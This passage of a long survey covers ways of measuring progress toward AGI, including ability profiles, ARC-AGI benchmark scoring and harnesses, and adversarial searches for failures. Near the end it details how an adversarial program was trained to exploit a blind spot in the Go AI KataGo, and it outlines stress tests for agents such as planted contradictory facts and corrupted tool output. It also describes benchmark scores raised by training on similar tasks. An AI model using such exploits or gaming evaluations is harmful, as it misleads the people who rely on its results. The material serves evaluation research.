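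It is also unclear what a person would score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in all ten areas, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably lose some marks in calculus or musical judgement. The examples are in English and assume some familiarity with American culture, so others would lose marks for reasons unrelated to their intelligence.

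### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues complained in March 2026 that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lacked robust comparisons with people. Their own framework also has ten parts, which they call faculties, but the two lists differ. Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
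- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties at once. The list doesn't include mathematics as a separate faculty. It also leaves out speed, because speed depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues would measure it alongside every faculty.

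The protocol has three stages. Examiners first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Some tasks should be easy for people and others hard. The formats should also vary, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score.

In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. This is a lower standard than the one in Levels of AGI, which uses skilled adults, and it doesn't change from task to task.

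In the third stage, examiners calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages with their margins of error. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results. A system below the human median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Even for that system, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

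Being above the median on all ten faculties is a demanding standard. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share must be higher. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would meet it. The other ten would have what Burnell and colleagues count as a significant weakness in a machine. For minimal AGI, which concerns what most people can do, a threshold nearer the bottom of the human range would make more sense.

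The two teams would also treat a model with a good automatic notebook differently. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system and ask only how well it keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, so the model could do well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a contortion. Burnell and colleagues recognise that tools can undermine a test, because if a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test measures its ability to search and not its memory. They require, at a minimum, that the people in the sample get the same tools.

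The researchers have not reported a profile of a real system, and the three profiles in their paper are of hypothetical ones. They found few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests of other faculties are public. They say they are working with academics on private replacements. For now the framework is a plan for collecting evidence, and nobody can use it to support or refute a claim that AGI has arrived.

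### Combining the scores

Averaging ten ability scores can hide a complete failure on one of them. If a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth, its ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 90%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes it zero. The minimum is also zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with averaging the scores.

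The choice of average matters more than modest changes to the weights. Giving memory storage double weight would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%, and leaving out speed would raise it to 60%. The next table shows how the choice of average changes the total for a system with nine perfect scores and one low score. The harmonic mean, in the fourth column, is 10 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores.

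| Weakest score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises unevenness. He objects that an arithmetic mean lets excellence in one area make up for total failure in another. His starting point is a formula that includes all four columns of the table as special cases. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

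*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, and low scores count for more as *p* falls. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and approaches the minimum as *p* falls without limit. Fourati considers the minimum impractical because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. He therefore calculates *M*ₚ for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

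A system that scored 57% on every ability would also score 57% on this measure. GPT-5 falls from 58%, which is Fourati's arithmetic mean and a point above the published total, to 24%. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. Fourati also imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% on memory storage and was otherwise the same. The arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to more than 50%.

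Both 16% and 24% depend on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because its score for memory storage is zero. To stop zeros from dominating the calculation, Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39% and its combined score about 36%. A memory test probably couldn't reliably tell a system with 1% of human ability from one with none, yet the combined score changes by 12 points.

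Fourati points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, are closer to his 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support for his figure, because the percentages come from different kinds of test and there is no reason 20% on one should mean the same as 20% on the other.

The penalty also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's 70% score for on-the-spot reasoning using geometric means of its five parts. The score fell to 19% with the original weights and 5% without them, because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation. An even finer division would probably produce more zeros, for people as well as machines.

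Any rule of this kind can misjudge people. A deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then give her a total of zero, even though she obviously has general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently, which suggests that a zero for hearing should count for much less than a zero for memory. No formula that treats all ten scores alike can do this.

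Another approach is to set a threshold for each ability and require a system to pass all of them. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. It takes the system's worst result within each family and defines each level by the thresholds the system must meet in every family. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) similarly requires a system to beat groups of experts by a statistically significant margin in every family to reach its top level, superintelligence. With thresholds, excellent mathematics can't make up for a very poor memory. The thresholds can also differ, so hearing could have a low one or none. Somebody still has to choose them, but readers can see and dispute each choice, which is difficult with an exponent in a formula.

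### Whether a list of human abilities fits a machine

The main objection to these profiles is that psychologists built CHC theory using factor analysis, which can only find abilities on which people differ. The analysis would miss any ability that every adult had to the same degree. A machine could lack such an ability and still do well on every test in the battery.

The groups may not apply to machines either. A few short tasks can measure a person's working memory, but in a machine they have the same weakness as the bar exam. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests may lack construct validity for computers, and said researchers should check them before use.

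Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated language models as if they were people taking an intelligence test. Across 39 models and 14 benchmarks, models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, a single underlying dimension explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with typically 40% to 60% in people. Krakauer also cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% across 591 models.

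Correlated scores across tests do not show that machines have more general intelligence than people. Later models tend to be better than earlier ones at everything, which produces a correlation even if the abilities have nothing else in common. The models also share much of their training data, and developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac describe the common factor as achievement rather than intelligence.

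The pattern may also be weakening. Across four benchmarks, the main dimension explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that the newer models are becoming more specialised, but he had complete results for only four of them and says he can't confirm it statistically.

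None of this confirms the ten groups in *A Definition of AGI*. The benchmarks Krakauer used did not test hearing or the ability to remember a conversation from the day before. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so a list of abilities based on differences between the two models would leave it out.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence and that CHC is the best-supported account of how human intelligence divides up. This is a good reason to use CHC to choose what to test. Their definition requires a system to match a well-educated adult, so the examiner needs a list of what such adults can do, which is useful even if a machine's abilities are organised quite differently. But their reply doesn't justify inferring a broad ability from a few sample tasks. They partly accept this, since they usually treat success on a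 particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having solved the task it represents.

Burnell and colleagues rely less on differences among people and also draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. The patient studies are especially useful because an injury can reveal an ability that healthy adults all share and therefore rarely notice. The researchers expect that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities missing from the list, such as perceiving their surroundings by laser, which some systems already do. The researchers call the framework a starting point and intend to revise it.

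They also admit that nobody has yet established how scores on the faculties relate to performance in real work. They expect, on theoretical grounds, that a system with poor planning will struggle with long tasks and that one with poor social understanding will struggle with people. Testing this would mean giving several systems both the cognitive tests and real jobs, then checking whether their weaknesses on the tests predict how they fail at the jobs.

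## Tests of learning in unfamiliar situations

A profile of abilities mostly records what a system can already do. Some researchers think this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can prepare a system for any task they know about in advance. They regard intelligence as the ability to cope with situations one has not been prepared for.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted one measure for people, dogs, robots and chatbots. IQ tests were unsuitable, partly because some of their tasks, such as remembering digits, are trivial for a machine. An IQ also only compares a person with a group, and some machines might be far outside any group's range. Legg and Hutter borrowed a method from animal psychology instead. An experimenter can't explain a task to a rat but can reward it with food, so in their scheme the environment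 sends the agent a numerical reward after each action. The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E, and

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action from everything it has seen so far
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1
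- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging an agent by its decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection matters because an agent that does well in a few very simple environments can outscore one that does well in thousands of complicated ones.

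Υ is hard to calculate because it depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that generates the environment μ. To find K(μ), a researcher would have to run every program shorter than the best one she has and check whether any of them generates the same environment. Some of these programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so a program that has run for a year without output might still produce the environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable". More computing brings an estimate closer to the true value, but the researcher never knows how close it is. The paper's prototype draws programs at random, short ones more often, and averages the agent's rewards. This avoids computing K, although a program drawn at random may not be the shortest one for its environment.

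Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a more practical substitute. They measure a program's complexity by its running time as well as its length, with each doubling of the time counting about as much as one more bit of length. A researcher can compute this because she can abandon any program once its running time makes it more complex than the best one found so far. They also exclude environments that reveal little about the agent, such as those with random rewards or those in which one early mistake is fatal. The test starts with simple environments, then moves to harder ones when the agent succeeds and easier ones when it fails. They call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop at any point and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

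### Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill

Neither measure accounts for how the agent acquired its ability. This matters because a real test contains a limited number of tasks, and developers can prepare for tasks like those. It wouldn't matter much if the test included every possible environment, since nobody could prepare for them all.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet built his theory around the problem that a developer can raise a program's skill at almost any fixed task by giving it more training data or writing human knowledge into it. High skill may therefore reflect the developer's effort more than the program's intelligence. Suppose two programs both win 80% of their games at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each game.

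Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors (what it knows at the start) and experience (the data or practice it gets) into skill at tasks it has not met before. His definition also gives a system more credit when the new tasks differ more from anything it has practised. A fair test must therefore use new tasks, limit practice, and assume the same prior knowledge in everyone who takes it. The prior knowledge Chollet chose is what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of ideas that people seem to have from birth, such as that objects persist when they move and that some things act on purpose.

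*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. An elderly doctor may be slow to learn new software but excellent at diagnosing a puzzling illness. Chollet's theory is more convincing as an account of what skill tests miss than as a complete definition of intelligence.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

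Chollet published the first ARC-AGI benchmark with the theory in 2019. Its grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and a task usually gives two to six examples of the hidden rule. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one kind of task in which objects move as if pulled by gravity. The solver might see blocks floating in one grid and resting at the bottom in the next, and must then show where the blocks in a new grid would land. People take about 30 seconds per task on average.

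Scores rose slowly at first, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The winner of a 2020 competition reached 20% by searching through combinations of simple hand-written operations. By early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score was only about 34%. OpenAI's o3-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, scored nearly 80% in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. This supports Chollet's distinction, since years of extra training data had helped much less than the ability to work on a new problem during the test.

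In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. A task might include a small key that pairs shapes with colours. The solver has to recognise the key and use it to recolour the matching shapes elsewhere in the grid. The Foundation tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people, who took about five minutes on average. ARC Prize (2025) reports that at least two people solved each task within two attempts.

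In August 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% a month later.

The Foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, achieved some of this progress by training models on many similar tasks, as Chollet had described. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the third version, a developer can have a model invent and solve new ARC-like tasks, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on its successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model has practised nearly every kind of puzzle. As evidence, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as ARC does.

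Small models give a clearer reason for caution, because they show that a high score need not come from a general system. Cognizant, a technology company, reports that a model it trained from scratch on ARC data alone solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, though it scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The model has 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it presumably can't do anything except these puzzles, since it has seen nothing else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about any benchmark built from one class of abstract puzzles, which may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

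### How ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with people

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or what the goal is. The games deliberately test both finding out what the task is and solving it. Legg and Hutter had warned in 2007 that results mix the two when an examiner can't tell the subject its goal.

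The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the game cd82, in which the player must reproduce a small picture shown in the corner. One action turns a container and another pours paint. Claude Opus 4.7 found both actions by its sixth step, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before dipping it. In another game, GPT-5.5 saw a vague resemblance to the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

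Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. The often-repeated claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Alberto had written in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%.

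The scoring rewards a player for using few actions. For each completed level the score is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline. To find *h*, the Foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one (the third best of four or five). A model that needs twice as many actions as this person gets 25%. The Foundation stops the model at five times the human number, when the level would be worth only 4%. A model that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, which the paper's text caps at 115% for a level, though its printed formula would allow 132%.

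Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so unusual speed on early levels can't make up for failing later ones.

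Only moves in the game count as actions. The model can think for any length of time, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this thinking is not penalised in the score. The Foundation chose to count actions because they show how much experience of a game the player needed. This fits Chollet's theory, but the count leaves out any experience the model brought from training.

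In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, when Alberto noted that scores would saturate by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% in September.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| What the solver does | infers a rule from examples | combines several rules or reads symbols | learns a game without instructions |
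| Time people take | about 30 seconds a task | about 5 minutes a task | median of 7.4 minutes an attempt |
| An early top score | 20% (2020) | 16% (August 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Time until a model scored about 80% or more | 5 years | under 15 months | under 6 months, with the more helpful harness |

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, which differ mainly in what the model retains between turns. On each turn, a model such as Astra reasons privately, then sends a reply containing its move. The Standard harness passes the reply on to the next turn but discards the reasoning, so the model retains only what it wrote in the reply. If it works out why the container in the paint game has to face a certain way but writes only "rotate", then on the next turn it can see that it rotated the container but has to work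 out the reason again.

The Provider Adapter harness gives the model its earlier reasoning back, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses *compaction*, summarising a conversation that has grown too long. The harness ARC Prize used in July instead cut off the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
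| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures come from different reasoning settings. When the setting is the same, the harness raises the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The rise of more than 60 points in the bottom row is harder to explain, because a model set to no reasoning should have little private reasoning to keep. Compaction and a fuller record of earlier moves may account for some of it.

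The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and took less than a third of the time. The adapter keeps the model's plan available, so the model doesn't have to keep generating a new one.

### Which score describes the model

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a simple interface that is the same for every company. The harness supplies all the information a player needs, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher figure to the surrounding software. It also notes that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.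 Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter.

OpenAI had made the opposite case in July. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, and its products use them this way. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The human testers also remembered why they had made their last move. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra did not change between the September runs.

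Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it. He allows general settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports them along with the cost. An earlier experiment shows the reason for this rule. A team at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with the harness and 0% without it, but scored 0% on another game in both cases. The strategy that the researchers had supplied didn't transfer. Retained reasoning contains no strategy for any game, and Astra's 99.9% came from games that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet.

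The 99.9% score is the better measure of how well Astra learns an unfamiliar game. A person who was made to forget her plans after every move would also score lower, and we would not treat that score as a measure of her real ability.

The Standard score is still informative because it depends on whether the model can tell what will be worth knowing later and write it down. The building firm's imaginary bookkeeper lacked this skill and failed because its notes left out the owner's remark about the timber invoices. Retained reasoning solves the problem within one game, but a model doing a job that lasts months will eventually have to rely on notes or summaries.

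The choice of harness also affects comparisons between companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter in November but 70.3% on the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%, although on ARC Prize's results page it is slightly behind GPT-6.2, at 97.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% with an adapter to 49.8% without one. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labelled.

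### What saturation shows

OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and people soon cited the score when claiming that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize replied that it had never treated saturation as proof of AGI and was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The benchmark's games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, whereas real situations are often open-ended.

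The Foundation regards the result as meaningful progress. This is consistent with Chollet's view, reported in the spring in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The result also contradicted the Foundation's prediction that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more actions than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

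The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Whether Astra was as efficient as a person on these games depends on whether efficiency is measured by the number of actions or by cost.

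It is also unclear from the score how much Astra had practised. The Foundation can refuse a harness built for the benchmark, but it can't inspect a company's training data to see whether the model has played thousands of similar games. Applying Chollet's theory requires knowing this, because a model that learned from such practice would deserve less credit for the same score. The Foundation's own competition suggests that specialised preparation can raise scores considerably. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 contest, which requires open-source programs that run offline, with 72.56%. The same lab had won a preview contest a year earlier, with different games, with 12.58%.

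### When people run out of easy tasks

Chollet has a separate criterion for AGI that doesn't depend on any one benchmark. In ARC Prize's 2025 wording, AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Each version of ARC-AGI is an attempt to find such tasks. Like Ng's test, the criterion has the advantage that developers can't train a model on tasks nobody has invented yet.

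So far, researchers have always been able to find tasks that people can do but on which the best models score very badly. The Foundation produced ARC-AGI-2 within months of reasoning models beginning to solve ARC-AGI-1, and had ARC-AGI-3 ready before models had saturated ARC-AGI-2. If physical tasks count, the gap remained even after models achieved near-perfect scores in late 2026. Two months after Astra's launch, LeCun gave the example of learning to drive with 20 hours of practice, which is easy for most teenagers.

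The word "easy" needs a stricter definition. ARC-AGI-3 can include a game that eight people in ten failed to finish. If an AI system fails at such a game, that is little evidence that it falls short of minimal AGI, because most people fail too. A better test of minimal AGI would include only tasks that nearly everyone who tried them completed. AI systems would then close the gap with people sooner, and any remaining failure would be stronger evidence that a system falls short.

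The criterion also requires the gap to be exactly zero, so a system that could do nearly all human work could be denied the label because of one trivial task that nobody needs done. Examiners who find no such task may not have searched hard enough, which is why Legg's proposal specifies a team and a period of months.

ARC-AGI-4, the next benchmark, may abandon the criterion that tasks should be easy for people. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027 and that it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, similarly describe the benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation. Some invention is easy for people, such as making up a game for bored children with whatever is in the room, and a test of that kind would still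 meet the criterion. But if ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that most people could never have, a model that fails it may still be minimal AGI and fall short only of full AGI.

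## Searching for tasks the system still fails

Calling a system AGI is a universal claim. On Legg's definition of minimal AGI, for example, it means the system can do every cognitive task that most people can do. A single failure can refute such a claim, but successes alone can't prove it, since the system might fail the next task. Legg's proposed test and Chollet's criterion both rely on this logic. Chollet's criterion is that people must run out of tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI.

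### Two proposals for a search

Legg told Patel that nobody will ever have a complete set of the things people can do, because there are too many, and that no single accomplishment would convince him. His test therefore includes a search for tasks the system fails, in addition to its thousands of tasks. On the Google DeepMind podcast, he said the searchers would have a month or two and could look inside the system and do whatever they like with it. The system fails the test if they find one ordinary task it can't do. If they find none, Legg accepts that a gap might still exist in principle, but he would call the system an AGI "for all practical purposes".

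Researchers with full access to a system can search for failures much more effectively than outsiders, who can only try tasks and see what happens. If they know what the developer trained the system on, they can choose tasks unlike anything in the training data, and if they can run the system millions of times, they can train another program to look for failures.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described a similar search in a 2025 interview with Fridman (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Examiners would try the system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. He had already said that finding an obvious hole in an AGI should take a team of experts a couple of months, whereas one person could find one in the systems of May 2025 within minutes, according to VentureBeat's *At Google I/O,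 Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance*.

Hassabis sets a higher standard than Legg's for minimal AGI. He wants a system that can do whatever the human brain can do, including what Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie did. A physicist who found that the system couldn't tell a promising research idea from a hopeless one might have found a flaw by Hassabis's standard but not by Legg's, because most people can't tell them apart either.

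Hassabis also requires *consistency*, meaning that the system performs about equally well on everything. In *The future of intelligence*, he and his interviewer Hannah Fry discuss models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but make basic mistakes in school mathematics. He considers this one of the main things to fix before AGI. Until then, users have to check a model's easy work as well as its hard work. In autumn 2026, the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* still listed inconsistency among the unsolved problems, even though Hassabis had just shortened his forecast for AGI to two or three years.

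### What 300 successes establish

Suppose an examiner draws 300 tasks at random from a large collection and the system gets every one right. If the system failed on 1% of the collection, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.99 to the power 300, or 4.9%. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After *n* successes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 tasks would bring it to 0.1% and 30,000 to 0.01%.

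Even with a failure rate limited to 1%, a system that does 100 tasks a day could still fail about once a day. The limit also applies only to tasks drawn at random from the same collection as the test tasks. If the examiner took that collection from professional exams, she can't learn from the result whether the system can follow a conversation between four people. She also can't draw tasks at random from everything people can do, because no complete list exists.

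Failures may also be concentrated in one kind of task. If the system can never read the time from a clock face, and such tasks make up 0.1% of the collection, a random draw of 300 tasks will contain no clocks 74% of the time. The examiner would then correctly report a failure rate below 1% without discovering that the system can't read clocks.

Legg's first stage has the opposite problem if examiners apply it literally. A system that gets 99.99% of tasks right, with errors scattered at random, has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without an error. Examiners would need to repeat each failed task with the details changed to find out whether the system had made a slip or couldn't do the task.

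### Searchers who choose their tasks

Deliberate search is much better than random sampling at finding failures concentrated in one kind of task, because a researcher who suspects that the system has trouble with clocks can test it on 20 clocks in the first hour. But if the system fails on 50 of the 60 tasks she chooses, this doesn't mean that it fails on 83% of tasks in general, because she chose tasks she thought it might fail.

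In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) suggest systematic ways to look for failures in AI agents. A tester can insert a fact that contradicts something the agent will read later, make the session so long that the model can no longer read the early part, put errors in the output of the agent's tools, or set a task that has no solution. Upreti and colleagues expect agents with the same overall score to respond differently, and expect those differences to predict how the agents will fail in use. They leave testing this to later work.

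When a team deliberately searches for failures and finds none, researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from that result, because it depends on the team's skill at searching. Organisers could estimate that skill by first giving the team a version of the system with planted weaknesses. Finding nothing in the real system would be much better evidence if the team had found nine of ten planted weaknesses than if it had found two. Natural weaknesses might still be harder to find than planted ones, as the history of computer Go suggests.

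### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, a neural network suggests promising moves and a search explores what might follow. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program considers.

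Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, by having it play many games against fixed versions of KataGo. The attacker began with random play against early, weaker versions and moved on to a stronger one when it won often enough. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network.

The first attacker exploited a technicality to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all of its 1,000 games.

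The researchers repeated the training against the protected version and produced an attacker with a more serious trick. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

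People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. An examiner who sampled thousands of ordinary games at random would probably have found nothing wrong, so random sampling and years of public use would both have supported the claim that KataGo had no weaknesses.

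This also weakens Legg's phrase "for all practical purposes". Until 2022, people could not, for all practical purposes, beat KataGo. After the discovery, other players used the trick by hand to beat several top Go programs. A gap that is very hard to find may be easy to exploit, so an unsuccessful search supports the claim of generality only until someone finds one.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some of KataGo's practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions containing the ring. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 version.

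In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence over a longer period and tried two more. In one, they trained a defender and an attacker alternately for nine rounds, so that the defender would meet many versions of the trick. In the other, they built a strong Go program using a transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network. They then trained new attackers against each program.

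| Program | Visits per move | Best new attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of May 2024, after practising with ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
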